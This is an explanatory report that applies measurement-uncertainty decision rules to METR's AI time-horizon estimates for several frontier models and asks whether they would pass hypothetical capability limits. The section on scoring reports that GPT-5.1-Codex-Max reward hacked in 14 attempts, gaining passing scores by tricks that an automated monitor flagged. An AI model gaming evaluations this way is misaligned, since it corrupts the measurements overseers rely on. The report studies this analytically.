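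Subtracting a guard band in minutes can cause serious errors when the uncertainty is as large as METR's. Dividing the interval's width in minutes by 3.92 gives a standard uncertainty of 70 minutes and a guard band of 115 minutes. For a four-hour limit, the resulting acceptance limit is 125 minutes, which happens to be almost right. For an eight-hour limit, it is 365 minutes, so a model with a measured time horizon of six hours would pass. If that model's relative uncertainty were the same as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's, the probability that its true time horizon exceeded eight hours would be 23 percent, when the rule is meant to keep it to 5 percent or less. For any limit shorter than 1 hour 55 minutes, subtraction would give a negative acceptance limit, which no model could meet.

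Eurachem's *Use of uncertainty in compliance* (2026), from a European network of analytical laboratories, shows that the choice of curve can reverse a verdict. In its example, a banned substance has a limit of 2 ng/g, the relative standard uncertainty is 35 percent, and the laboratory wants to be 95 percent sure before it declares a violation. The acceptance limit is 3.6 ng/g with a lognormal curve and 3.2 ng/g with a normal curve, so a sample measured at 3.3 ng/g fails only if the laboratory assumes a normal curve. The second edition of the full guide behind the leaflet, *Use of uncertainty information in compliance assessment* (edited by Williams and Magnusson, 2021), added the lognormal curve for some asymmetric cases.

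The factor of 1.91 is specific to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 56 minutes on the same task suite, with an interval from 28 to 94 minutes. That gives a u of 0.31 and a factor of 1.66, so the acceptance limit for a four-hour rule would be 144 minutes. A rule that uses each model's own uncertainty therefore sets a stricter cutoff for models that are measured less precisely.

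### Verdicts at four and eight hours

The conformance probability uses the same formula as the diode, with logarithms in place of volts:

z = ln(limit/time horizon)/u

For the four-hour limit, z is ln(240/162)/0.393 ≈ 1.00, so the conformance probability is Φ(1.00), or 84 percent. For the eight-hour limit, z is 2.76 and the probability is 99.7 percent. Doubling the limit lowers the specific risk of a pass from 16 percent to 0.3 percent.

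The table applies four decision rules to the measured 2 hours 42 minutes. Both guarded rules cap the probability of the error they guard against at 5 percent, and the four-way statement uses a band of U = 2u on each side of the limit.

| Rule | Cutoffs for a 4-hour limit | Verdict | Cutoffs for an 8-hour limit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple acceptance | 4 h | Pass | 8 h | Pass |
| Guarded acceptance | 2 h 6 min | Fail | 4 h 11 min | Pass |
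| Guarded rejection | 7 h 38 min | Pass | 15 h 16 min | Pass |
| Four-way statement | 1 h 49 min, 4 h, 8 h 47 min | Conditional pass | 3 h 39 min, 8 h, 17 h 33 min | Pass |

The choice of rule changes the verdict at a four-hour limit but not at an eight-hour one. At four hours, simple acceptance passes GPT-5.1-Codex-Max despite a 16 percent chance that it is over the limit, and guarded acceptance fails it despite an 84 percent chance that it is under. Passing the model has the lower expected loss if a false acceptance is less than 0.84/0.16, or about 5.3, times as bad as a false rejection. A regulator who thought that missing a capable model was ten times as bad as burdening a harmless one should therefore fail it.

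In the speeding example, 99.9 percent confidence required a radar reading only 7 percent over the limit. A regulator using guarded rejection who wanted the same confidence would multiply the four-hour limit by e^(3.09 × 0.393), or 3.37, and could act only once a model's measured time horizon reached about 13 hours 28 minutes.

The wide guard band also makes guarded acceptance hard to satisfy. If a model's true time horizon were 2 hours 42 minutes and METR measured it again with the same uncertainty, the model would fail the four-hour rule about 74 percent of the time. To have a 95 percent chance of passing, the model would need a true time horizon of at most about 66 minutes, little more than a quarter of the limit.

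A more precise measurement would narrow the guard band. To pass with a reading of 162 minutes, the model would need a u of 0.24 or less, which corresponds to an interval of roughly 101 to 259 minutes. If the uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of independent tasks, METR would need about 2.7 times as many independent tasks to reach that u. Rerunning the model on the same tasks would help much less, since METR attributes much of the uncertainty to which tasks are in the suite.

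In January 2026, METR listed the same model at 173 minutes on the same suite, with an interval from 81 to 411 minutes. Those figures raise u to 0.41 and lower the conformance probability at four hours to 79 percent, but they don't change any verdict in the table.

### The guard band and the upper confidence bound

Under guarded acceptance, a model passes if its measured time horizon is no more than the limit divided by 1.91. The upper end of a one-sided 95 percent confidence interval is 1.91 times the measured time horizon, so checking that it is no more than the limit gives the same verdict, provided that both tests use the same u. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the upper end is 162 × 1.91, or 309 minutes, so the model fails at a four-hour limit but would pass at an eight-hour limit.

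A reader of METR's report can therefore apply a guard band without calculating one. METR publishes two-sided 95 percent intervals, so requiring the upper end to be within the limit is the same as guarded acceptance with a 2.5 percent ceiling. The upper end for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is 350 minutes, so under this rule the model fails a 240-minute limit and passes a 480-minute limit. Under guarded rejection with the same ceiling, a model fails only if the lower end of its interval is above the limit.

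JCGM 106 states that if an interval with 95 percent coverage lies entirely within the permitted range, the conformance probability is at least 95 percent, whatever the shape of the curve. If the interval extends past the limit, no definite statement is possible without knowing the shape. The interval of 75 to 350 minutes extends past four hours, so the 84 percent figure depends on the lognormal curve.

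METR used an upper bound in a similar way in the same evaluation. To estimate how capable OpenAI's models might become over the following six months, it combined the uncertainty in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon with the uncertainty in how fast time horizons had grown across earlier OpenAI models. It also moved the starting point back 60 days, in case OpenAI was already using a similar model internally. The 97.5th percentile of the projections for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes, and METR thought most reasonable versions of the calculation would stay below 20 hours. It considered even 20 hours too low for the dangers it was assessing, such as AI that speeds up AI research more than tenfold.

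Comparing the 97.5th percentile with a tolerable level is guarded acceptance with a 2.5 percent ceiling on the chance that the true value exceeds that level, although METR does not call it that. The 20-hour level was a judgment about risk, not a regulatory limit. METR also applied the test to future models, so the margin had to cover growth in time horizons as well as measurement error.

### Reading a bootstrap interval as a probability

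The 95 percent in a confidence interval is a property of the procedure. If METR repeated the whole study many times with new tasks, about 95 percent of the intervals should contain the true time horizon. A conformance probability, however, applies to one model after one measurement, so calculating it from the interval requires several assumptions. The 84 percent figure depends on all of them.

One assumption is that real estimates scatter around the true time horizon by the same factors as the bootstrap estimates scatter around 162 minutes, without consistently landing too high or too low. The next case, Claude Opus 4.6, covers errors that redrawing the same data cannot reveal.

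The true value must also be the quantity that the bootstrap intervals estimate. According to METR, its intervals show how much an estimate might change if METR replaced every task in the suite with a new one. The true value is then the time horizon over a large hypothetical population of tasks, from which METR's 170 are a sample. METR acknowledges that it had no rigid criteria for selecting tasks, so it is unclear exactly what that population contains. If a regulation instead applied the limit only to performance on those 170 tasks, only the variation between attempts would count as measurement error. METR notes that its intervals overstate that variation, so the guard band could be narrower. But regulators would presumably care about the model's ability beyond those tasks.

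The last assumption concerns what the tester knew before the measurement. JCGM 106 lets testers use the measurement alone when they knew little beforehand, but they still have to express that limited knowledge on some scale, and the choice of scale matters when the uncertainty is this large. The 84 percent figure assumes that ranges spanning the same ratio are equally likely beforehand, so a time horizon between one and two hours is as plausible as one between two and four. Assuming instead that ranges spanning the same number of minutes are equally likely gives more weight to long time horizons, which moves the center of the curve from 162 to 189 minutes and lowers the conformance probability to 73 percent.

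In practice, METR had a good idea of the likely result before the test, because time horizons had followed a fairly steady trend. Suppose a tester had expected 2 hours 30 minutes, with the same standard uncertainty on the log scale as the measurement. The combined estimate is the geometric mean of the expected 150 minutes and the measured 162, or 156 minutes, and its standard uncertainty is 0.393/√2, or 0.28. The conformance probability rises to 94 percent. If the tester had expected four hours, it would be 76 percent. These calculations also assume that the errors in the expectation and the measurement are independent, which is doubtful when the expectation comes from earlier models that METR tested on the same tasks.

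A regulator could avoid the argument over prior knowledge by stating the rule in terms of the confidence bound. The rule would then guarantee that a model exactly at the limit passes no more than 5 percent of the time. This is still useful, but it doesn't give the probability that a particular model, such as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, meets the limit.

### Using the percentiles directly

The formula with u works because GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's interval is symmetric in logarithms. Many intervals are not symmetric in this way, but a tester who has the individual bootstrap results does not need the formula. The conformance probability is the share of the bootstrap time horizons within the limit. If 8,400 of the 10,000 were 240 minutes or less, the probability would be 84 percent. For guarded acceptance with a 5 percent ceiling, the tester sorts the 10,000 values from shortest to longest and checks whether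 the 9,500th is within the limit. JCGM 106 allows this because it defines the conformance probability for a curve of any shape and accepts numerical approximations. METR keeps data for its estimates in a public repository.

If only the interval is available, the tester can calculate u from the half on the same side as the limit. For example, METR's January 2026 listing gives Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of 289 minutes on the older suite, with an interval from 110 to 1,268 minutes. The whole interval gives a u of 0.62, but the upper half alone gives ln(1,268/289)/1.96, or 0.75. At a 24-hour limit, the risk of a false acceptance is 0.5 percent with the whole-interval u and 1.7 percent with the upper-half u, so using the whole interval would understate the risk by a factor of more than three.

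There is also more than one way to turn bootstrap results into an interval. METR uses the percentile method, which takes the middle 95 percent of the values. The basic bootstrap, another standard method, uses the spread of the redrawn estimates around the original estimate to approximate the original's own error. If the redrawn estimates sometimes overshoot by a lot, the original might have overshot too, so this method places the long tail below the estimate instead of above it. On the log scale, it would change Claude Opus 4.5's interval to about 66 to 759 minutes, lowering the upper end from 21 hours to less than 13. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the two methods give the same interval because it is symmetric around the estimate on the log scale. A rule for general use would have to specify the method.

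### How scoring and software change the reading

The measured value of 162 minutes depends on how METR scored the attempts. An automated monitor checked 385 of them and flagged 27 as possible reward hacking, which means getting a passing score by a trick. METR's staff reviewed those 27 and judged that 14, about 4 percent of the attempts checked, were real cases. Counting them as failures lowered the time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes. If they had counted as successes, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would still have met a four-hour limit under simple acceptance, but by only 12 minutes.

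METR also found seven tasks that were ambiguous or assumed tools the agent did not have. Leaving them out raised the time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. Also counting the tricks as successes raised it to about 5 hours 15 minutes, with an interval from 2 hours to 17.4 hours. With that last estimate and interval, the model would fail the four-hour limit under simple acceptance, and its conformance probability would be about 30 percent.

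METR considered the 14 cases unambiguous cheating. It also warned that removing faulty tasks after examining only failures is highly biased, because faulty tasks that the model happened to pass stay in. None of the alternatives changed METR's conclusion about risk, since five hours was still far below the level that worried it. A four-hour limit would leave much less room for such differences.

The scaffold, the program that gives a model its tools and feeds the results back to it, can instead lower the estimate. METR normally uses its own scaffold, but when it tried OpenAI's Codex scaffold, the estimated time horizon was less than an hour. METR could not use exactly the same tasks, and it suspects that Codex is designed for a different way of working. Even so, a reading below an hour would pass the four-hour limit under guarded acceptance, unless its uncertainty were much larger. A developer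 free to choose the scaffold could therefore turn a fail into a pass without changing the model, so the scaffold, the scoring and the guard band all have to be settled before the test.

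## What the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 leaves out

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and METR estimated its time horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, gave the 95 percent confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Cotra does not take the 12-hour figure literally, partly because the task suite has few very long tasks. If a rule allowed only models with a time horizon of eight hours or less, the estimate would be about 50 percent over the limit, but the interval would still include values on both sides of it.

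### No firm verdict at eight hours

The limit is below the estimate, so only the lower half of the interval is relevant. That half gives a standard uncertainty of ln(11.98/5.3)/1.96, or 0.42 on the log scale, and a conformance probability of 17 percent. Using the whole interval raises the probability to 26 percent. Using the basic bootstrap, which puts the long tail below the estimate, raises it to 32 percent.

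Opus 4.6 fails under simple acceptance. It also fails under guarded acceptance, because the upper end of its interval is far above eight hours, but it passes under guarded rejection, because the lower end is below eight hours. Neither the developer nor the regulator can therefore prove whether the model meets the limit, and under ISO 10576 the result would be inconclusive. A regulator who had to choose should fail the model, unless a false rejection would be at least five times as bad as a false acceptance.

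With the same interval, the conformance probability for a four-hour limit is only 0.4 percent, so the model clearly fails. For a 24-hour limit it is 79 percent, so the model would pass under simple acceptance but not under guarded acceptance.

All these probabilities depend on METR's interval, which covers uncertainty from the choice of tasks and from chance in individual attempts. In March 2026 METR published a note by Alexander Barry on how much other choices in the analysis could change the estimates. Its main example is Opus 4.6, which had the longest time horizon at the time and solved so much of the suite that the results only loosely constrained its curve.

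### How failures on one-minute tasks raise the time horizon

METR's curve has two parameters for each model, the time horizon h and the slope β. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's slope was about 1, but METR's figures for Opus 4.6 imply an 80 percent time horizon of about 70 minutes, which makes β only about 0.6. At that slope, the predicted success rate falls slowly, from 56 percent for eight-hour tasks to 40 percent for 24-hour tasks. The verdict at an eight-hour limit therefore depends on the difference between 56 and 50 percent.

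A shallow slope also lengthens the time horizon of a strong model. Suppose the results fix one point on the curve, an 80 percent success rate at 70 minutes. The curve then reaches 50 percent at 70 × 4^(1/β) minutes, where β is the slope. That is 4 hours 40 minutes if β is 1, but about 11 hours 45 minutes if β is 0.6.

Failures on very short tasks make the fitted slope shallower. Logistic regression finds the curve that makes the observed results most probable, so a failure that is nearly impossible under a given curve makes that curve a much worse fit. For a model with a 12-hour horizon, the predicted chance of failing a one-minute task is about 1 in 720 with a slope of 1 and about 1 in 53 with a slope of 0.6. Language models occasionally fail trivial tasks, so the shallower curve fits better, even though those failures have nothing to do with tasks that take a day.

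METR demonstrated the effect by changing all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. A model with these results would be strictly better, but the change lowered the 50 percent time horizon from 12 hours to 9, while the 80 percent time horizon almost doubled to more than two hours. The change had a large effect only on Opus 4.6. If a rule set an upper limit on the 50 percent horizon, a developer could bring such a model closer to passing by fixing its careless mistakes.

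The modelling mistake that METR corrected on 3 March 2026 also made the slopes too shallow. METR's software was supposed to find the values of h and β that maximized the log-likelihood, a measure of how well the curve fits the results. Instead it maximized 10 times the log-likelihood minus β², and the β² term pulled every slope toward zero. The software now multiplies the log-likelihood by 100,000, so the β² term no longer has any practical effect. The mistake had raised the 50 percent horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones. The largest reduction that METR reported was 20 percent, which would lower a 15-hour horizon to 12 hours and could change a fail to a pass with no new attempts.

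METR also tried eleven other ways of relating success to task length. Some cap the predicted success rate at 99.5 percent, so that a failure on a trivial task has less effect on the fit. Others use a curve with thicker tails, or minimize squared errors, which limits the influence of any one result. The simplest averages the success rate on all tasks within a factor of two of a given length. For Opus 4.6, the 50 percent horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 across the methods. The largest reduction in the horizon of any recent model was 35 percent, which would put Opus 4.6 at 7 hours 47 minutes.

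One of the eleven methods assumes that every model has the same slope. To compare the methods, METR left out one family of tasks at a time, fitted the curve to the rest, and predicted the results on the missing family. The shared slope had the lowest error on both of METR's measures. Under this method, Opus 4.6 has a time horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes, according to METR's figures. If the relative uncertainty stayed the same, the conformance probability at eight hours would be 46 percent.

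This is a good reason to doubt the 12-hour figure, but not a conclusive one. The comparison pools results from all the models, most of which are much weaker than Opus 4.6, so a shared slope could predict best overall and still be wrong for Opus 4.6.

### Public and private tasks

Thirty-four of the 228 tasks in METR's suite are public, so a developer could in principle have trained a model on them. When METR recalculated the 50 percent time horizons using only private tasks, most changed by 5 to 10 percent. The estimate for Opus 4.6 fell by 40 percent to 7 hours 11 minutes, which is under the limit.

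Nearly all of that drop came from the five machine learning research problems in METR's suite that come from the RE-Bench benchmark. On four of them, Claude Opus 4.5 had succeeded in an average of 25 percent of its attempts, and Opus 4.6 succeeded in more than 95 percent. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorized the problems. METR noted that Opus 4.6 seems to be particularly good at optimization, the skill RE-Bench tests.

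If METR is right, the public tasks are fair evidence and there is no reason to prefer the lower figure. The drop then shows how much a few tasks can affect the result. The bootstrap already covers much of that effect, because some of its redrawn suites contain few of the RE-Bench problems and others contain several copies of them. But if the model had seen solutions in training, the estimate would be biased upward, and the bootstrap would not reveal the bias because it only redraws the same results.

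### Noise in the human times

METR's calculation treats the human time for each task as exact, but METR estimates that about one in five individual timings is off from the task's true length by more than a factor of three. Where nobody completed a task, a researcher estimated its length, and about one in five of those estimates is off by more than a factor of four. METR lacks a usable measured time for 29 percent of the tasks, according to Nguyen and Fithian, and Cotra notes that long tasks are more likely to lack one.

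Errors in recorded task times tend to lengthen the time horizons of the strongest models. The longest recorded times are likely to be overestimates, so a model that solves a task that actually takes eight hours may get credit for sixteen. The errors also make the curve shallower by mixing tasks of different true lengths.

METR estimated the size of the effect in two ways. The simpler one was to count every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task. This lowered the 50 percent time horizons of recent models by 10 to 15 percent, which would put Opus 4.6 between about 10 hours 10 minutes and 10 hours 50 minutes. Some models still had horizons above eight hours, which METR took as a sign that the high figures did not come from grossly overestimating the length of the longest tasks.

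Cotra's count of the long tasks provides a rough check that doesn't require fitting a curve. Of the suite's 19 tasks with estimated lengths of more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved four reliably, ten some of the time and five never. If it solved the middle group half the time, its overall success rate on these tasks was 47 percent. A rate that close to half suggests a time horizon above eight hours, provided that the recorded lengths are about right.

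The second method, SIMEX (simulate and extrapolate), deliberately adds noise to the data. METR multiplied the human times by random factors whose spread matched the existing errors, then refitted the curve. It repeated this for 200 simulated datasets at each of several noise levels. For Opus 4.6, METR's result implies that doubling the noise variance made the time horizon about 57 percent longer on average. Extending the trend back to zero noise means dividing the published estimate by 1.57, which gives 7 hours 38 minutes.

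The extrapolation is fragile because METR has data only for higher noise levels. Doubling the noise in the data sometimes left the time horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it. METR considers a reduction of about 30 percent in the leading models' time horizons plausible but cannot rule out anything from 0 to 60 percent.

The table shows how each change to the analysis affects the estimate for Opus 4.6.

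| Analysis | 50 percent time horizon | Eight-hour limit |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fit | 11 h 59 min | Over |
| Task lengths capped at 8 h | About 10 h 10 min to 10 h 50 min | Over |
| Every task under 15 min counted as a success | 9 h | Over |
| Same slope for every model | About 8 h 20 min | Over |
| Human times corrected for noise | 7 h 38 min | Under |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | Under |
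| Private tasks only, corrected for noise | 5 h 20 min | Under |

METR repeated the noise correction with three other curves. On the full suite, the four corrected figures for Opus 4.6 ranged from 6 hours 49 minutes to 7 hours 51 minutes, all under the limit.

### Failed human attempts and a change of yardstick

All the changes in the table lower the estimate, but METR may have lowered it already by leaving out failed human attempts. When someone gives up on a task after five hours, that suggests the task takes longer than five hours. METR explained in its January 2026 note that it leaves these attempts out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task.

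ErnestScribbler, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, estimated in November 2026 that taking failed attempts into account raised time horizons by 28 to 47 percent. An increase of that size would put Opus 4.6's time horizon between about 15 hours 20 minutes and 17 hours 40 minutes, much further over the limit.

The same analysis found that including random errors in the human times widened the confidence intervals for the time horizons by 14 percent, and that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would shift every time horizon by a factor of 2.3, up or down. METR's curve depends only on the ratio between the time horizon and the task length, so if all the human times are too long by some factor, all the time horizons are too long by the same factor.

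Such an error could come from the choice of people. METR acknowledges that top engineers and people who already knew the project would be faster than the professionals it hired. Using an arithmetic mean instead of a geometric mean would also have made average task lengths about 25 percent longer.

A constant shift is a serious problem when comparing one model with a fixed limit, but it matters much less for the trend. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time of AI time horizons moved by less than 10 percent in every variation. The exception might be a bias that could not be tested with the available data. If METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and the doubling time could change too.

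### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

In fitting its curve, METR also assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the human time. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at UC Berkeley, tested this in October 2026 using METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs. They replaced the straight line with a spline, a flexible curve that in their model could bend but never decrease. They used the same spline for all the AIs, so it converts human time into difficulty for AI in general.

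The spline was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks in that stretch were about equally hard for AI, even though some took people ten times as long as others. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are the same tenfold jump on METR's chart.

Nguyen and Fithian built two statistical models around the spline. The first only replaced the straight line with it. The second also gave each task its own difficulty, because tasks of the same length can differ, and accounted for similarities within task families and for repeated attempts at the same task. If those attempts were independent, METR's curve would predict that an AI passes all or fails all of its attempts at a task about 60 percent of the time. The actual figure was 83 percent, so repeated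 attempts provide much less new information than independent ones would.

The 79 task families were divided into five groups, and each model predicted the results in each group from those in the other four. Four scores and three ways of weighting the tasks gave 12 comparisons. Both new models did better than the shared-slope version of METR's curve on all 12, and the shared-slope version did better than METR's standard curve on 11.

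Most of the improvement came from AIs with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates for those AIs were outside METR's 95 percent intervals. For most individual AIs, though, the difference in scores was too uncertain to tell which model was better. The new curves nearly matched the shared-slope curve for the strongest AIs, so the flat stretch is not a reason to change the estimate for Opus 4.6. However, the study adds support for the shared slope, which lowered that estimate to about 8 hours 20 minutes.

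The flat stretch would matter a lot for a limit such as ten minutes. Two AIs with almost the same ability could have time horizons of 5 and 20 minutes, and a small error in measuring either one could put it on the wrong side of the limit. The hypothetical limits of 4, 8 and 24 hours all fall where the spline is close to straight.

### An uncertainty budget for Opus 4.6

Metrologists list sources of error in an uncertainty budget, a table that gives a standard uncertainty for each. If the errors are independent, the combined standard uncertainty is the square root of the sum of the squared standard uncertainties. When a laboratory knows only the range of an error, it often treats every value in the range as equally likely. The standard uncertainty is then the width of the range divided by √12.

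The budget below applies this method to Opus 4.6 on the log scale. The numbers in its last column are illustrative and do not come from METR or the metrology bodies. They are based on the assumption that effects reported for recent models in general also apply to Opus 4.6.

| Source | In METR's interval? | Effect on the estimate | Standard uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks and luck on attempts | Yes | 5.3 to 66 h | 0.42 (lower half) |
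| Random errors in human times | No | Interval 14% wider | 0.23 |
| Upward bias from those errors | No | 0 to 60% lower | 0.26 |
| Shape of the curve | No | 0 to 35% lower | 0.12 |
| Failed human attempts | No | 0 to 47% higher | 0.11 |
| Public tasks | Largely | 40% lower without them | Included in the first row |
| Choice of people to time | No | Factor of 2.3 either way | 0.83 (not in the total) |

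The first five rows give a combined standard uncertainty of 0.57, compared with 0.42 for the bootstrap alone. For an eight-hour limit, a regulator who wanted to be 95 percent sure before failing a model would need a reading of almost 16 hours using the bootstrap figure, or more than 20 hours using the combined figure.

METR points out that reasonable changes to the analysis generally keep the estimate inside the confidence interval, and it considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty. Task choice is also the largest source in the budget, at least among those included in the total. Only two estimates fall outside the interval. Both combine private tasks, the noise correction and a different curve, and they came to 5 hours 9 minutes and 5 hours 13 minutes, below the interval's lower end of about 5 hours 18 minutes.

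An estimate can stay inside a wide interval and still cross a limit. Most of METR's changes move the estimate in the same direction, which suggests a bias. Under JCGM 106, a laboratory should correct for known systematic effects before it applies a decision rule. Correcting by the log-scale midpoint of each range in the budget would lower the estimate for Opus 4.6 to about 7 hours 25 minutes. That may correct for the same error twice, since METR found that the different curves nearly agreed after it corrected for noise. Without the correction for the curve, the estimate would be about 9 hours 10 minutes.

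Depending on which of these estimates is right, the conformance probability at eight hours is between 40 and 55 percent, instead of the 17 percent that METR's interval implies. At four hours it is between 7 and 14 percent instead of 0.4 percent, so that verdict is also less certain than it looked. METR warns against relying too much on its noise-corrected figures, and a different range for that source of uncertainty would change the results considerably. The budget is therefore stronger evidence that the 17 percent is too precise than that any particular replacement is correct.

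The total excludes uncertainty from the choice of people because a regulator could remove it by defining an hour as an hour of work by the people METR hired, under METR's conditions. If the rule instead meant an hour of work by an expert who already knew the project, converting METR's hours to that expert's hours would be very uncertain. Including that uncertainty would raise the combined standard uncertainty from 0.57 to about 1.0.

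### Whether a time horizon has one true value

JCGM 106 assumes that the quantity being measured has an essentially unique true value. Nguyen and Fithian define the true time horizon as the task length at which an AI would succeed 50 percent of the time on tasks drawn at random from a specified population. There is exactly one such length if the success rate always falls as tasks get longer.

The definition works only if somebody specifies the population, which METR has done only loosely. Nguyen and Fithian also list questions that anyone using time horizons should answer, including whether the tasks represent real work and whether human time has the same objective meaning across tasks. They assume favorable answers to these questions and test only how well human time predicts difficulty.

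Their results suggest another candidate for the true value, which is an AI's general ability at the suite. Their second model gives each AI an ability score based on its performance on all the tasks, not expressed in human time. After rescaling, these scores were almost identical to METR's published time horizons, and closer to them than the new model's own time horizons were. METR's figures may therefore describe general ability better than they describe the length of task an AI can complete, and the two differ noticeably in the flat stretch.

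Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that no scale measures AI capability in equal steps, as the Celsius scale does for temperature. This is a serious objection to claims about how fast AI is improving, but a less serious one to using a limit, because a pass or fail verdict depends only on which side of the limit a model is on.

Two reasonable definitions of the 80 percent time horizon can produce very different numbers. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, reanalyzed METR's data with a Bayesian model in which tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. The 80 percent horizon could then mean the length at which an AI has an 80 percent chance of succeeding on a task of typical difficulty, or the length at which it succeeds at 80 percent of attempts on average, over all tasks of that length. Moss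 calls the second the marginal horizon and argues that it is the one that matters in practice.

Suppose an AI has an 80 percent chance of success on a one-hour task of typical difficulty. Half of all one-hour tasks are harder, with a 35 percent chance of success, and half are easier, with a 97 percent chance. The average chance is 66 percent, because the harder tasks lower it more than the easier ones raise it. The AI's 80 percent horizon is therefore one hour if it is defined by the typical task, but shorter if it is defined by the average across tasks. If the chance on the typical task were 50 percent, the same differences in difficulty would give chances of 12 and 88 percent, which average to 50, so the two definitions would agree.

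In Moss's model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at 80 percent reliability was 21 minutes for typical tasks and 0.8 minutes for the average over all tasks. METR had reported about 15 minutes. Moss concluded that METR was reporting the horizon for typical tasks and overstating what AI could do at 80 percent reliability by roughly a factor of ten.

People who work with METR replied in the comments that its method is closer to the marginal definition. METR fits its curve to every attempt at every task, so hard tasks already lower the success rate at each length. Moss conceded that calling METR's figure typical was wrong, but doubted that it was marginal, because METR never explicitly averages over differences in difficulty. For Claude Opus 4.5, Moss's two horizons were about 110 and 5 minutes, and METR's was 42 minutes.

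A statistician who works with METR had built a similar Bayesian model and obtained 80 percent horizons about twice as long as METR's, despite using the marginal definition. The statistician suspected that Moss's horizons were so short because the analysis mixed tasks with measured human times and tasks with estimated ones. Errors in the estimates would then look like differences in difficulty. This explanation is plausible, but they did not settle the question in their exchange. Moss agreed that a proper answer would require modelling the human times.

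This is an argument for stating a limit in terms of the 50 percent horizon, where the two definitions agree, at least when difficulty varies symmetrically. The 80 percent horizon also has a statistical weakness, because METR's curve has only two parameters and cannot fit the top and bottom of the success range separately. METR warns that an AI's 80 percent horizon can therefore get shorter when the AI improves at long tasks it usually fails.

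An 80 percent horizon is closer than a 50 percent horizon to what most people mean by being able to do a task. For Opus 4.6, the 50 percent horizon is about 12 hours and the 80 percent horizon is about 70 minutes. Changes to the analysis often move the two in opposite directions. METR's noise correction, for example, lowered the 50 percent horizon by 36 percent and raised the 80 percent horizon by 9 percent. If the eight-hour limit applied to the 80 percent horizon, Opus 4.6 would be well below the limit. Doubling that horizon, the largest increase METR found for a recent model with any of its alternative curves, would bring it to only 2 hours 20 minutes.

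## Claude Mythos Preview and the upper end of the measuring range

On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its list of time horizons. It estimated the model's time horizon at 16 hours or more, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite take people 16 hours or more. The same day, METR posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current suite.

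### One result against three limits

An eight-hour limit lies below the whole interval, so Mythos Preview fails it under simple acceptance, guarded acceptance and guarded rejection. The lower half of the interval gives a standard uncertainty of 0.32 on the log scale (ln(16/8.5)/1.96) and a conformance probability of 1.6 percent. The table adds limits of 16 and 24 hours. The limits are again hypothetical, and neither METR nor the metrology bodies made these calculations. The two guarded rules have a 2.5 percent ceiling, so their results depend only on whether the limit is inside the interval.

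| Limit | Conformance probability if the estimate is exactly 16 h | Simple acceptance | Guarded acceptance | Guarded rejection | ISO 10576 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 h | 1.6% | Fail | Fail | Fail | Does not conform |
| 16 h | 50% | No verdict | Fail | Pass | Inconclusive |
| 24 h | 74% | No verdict | Fail | Pass | Inconclusive |

With a limit of either 16 or 24 hours, the guarded rules give opposite verdicts only because they put the burden of proof on different sides. Simple acceptance gives no verdict because it needs a single measured value, and "at least 16 hours" isn't one. It covers both 16 hours, which would pass a 24-hour limit, and 30 hours, which would fail it.

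The fail at eight hours is firm on METR's published interval, but the lower end is only half an hour above the limit. A downward correction of 6 percent would bring the limit inside the interval. Several of the changes METR tried for Claude Opus 4.6, including using different curves, had larger effects.

Two forecasts based on the model's other test scores differed widely. Donahue (2026) compared the time horizons of 14 recent reasoning models with their general capability scores and predicted about 16 hours for Mythos Preview. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. It converted the model's jump on that index into 2.86 doublings of Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon, which gives 87 hours. The 87-hour forecast is outside METR's interval, but both forecasts are consistent with "at least 16 hours." A 24-hour limit would fall between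 them, so whether the model passed would depend on which forecast was used.

Anthropic's own tests give the longer forecast some support, but three tasks are weak evidence. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* notes that Mythos Preview completed two of three research tasks that would take a human expert more than 40 hours, and infers that its time horizon is probably above 40 hours. If the model's curve has a slope of 0.6, like that of Opus 4.6, then with a time horizon of 16 hours it would complete a 40-hour task about 37 percent of the time, and at least two of three such tasks about 30 percent of the time. With a time horizon of 87 hours, it would complete at least two about 67 percent of the time. The result favors 87 hours over 16 by only about two to one.

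### Why the suite needs tasks on both sides of the limit

To find the task length at which the success rate crosses 50 percent, a tester needs some shorter tasks and some longer ones. With only shorter tasks, the tester has to extend the curve beyond the data, and small errors in the data become large errors in the estimate.

Suppose a model succeeds at 80 percent of four-hour tasks and 70 percent of eight-hour tasks, and the suite has nothing longer. METR's curve through those two points reaches 50 percent at 24 hours. If the success rate on the eight-hour tasks were 65 percent, the curve would reach 50 percent at 14 hours, and if it were 75 percent, at 113 hours. METR's suite has 26 tasks between 8 and 16 hours. With that many tasks, the standard error of a 70 percent success rate is about nine percentage points.

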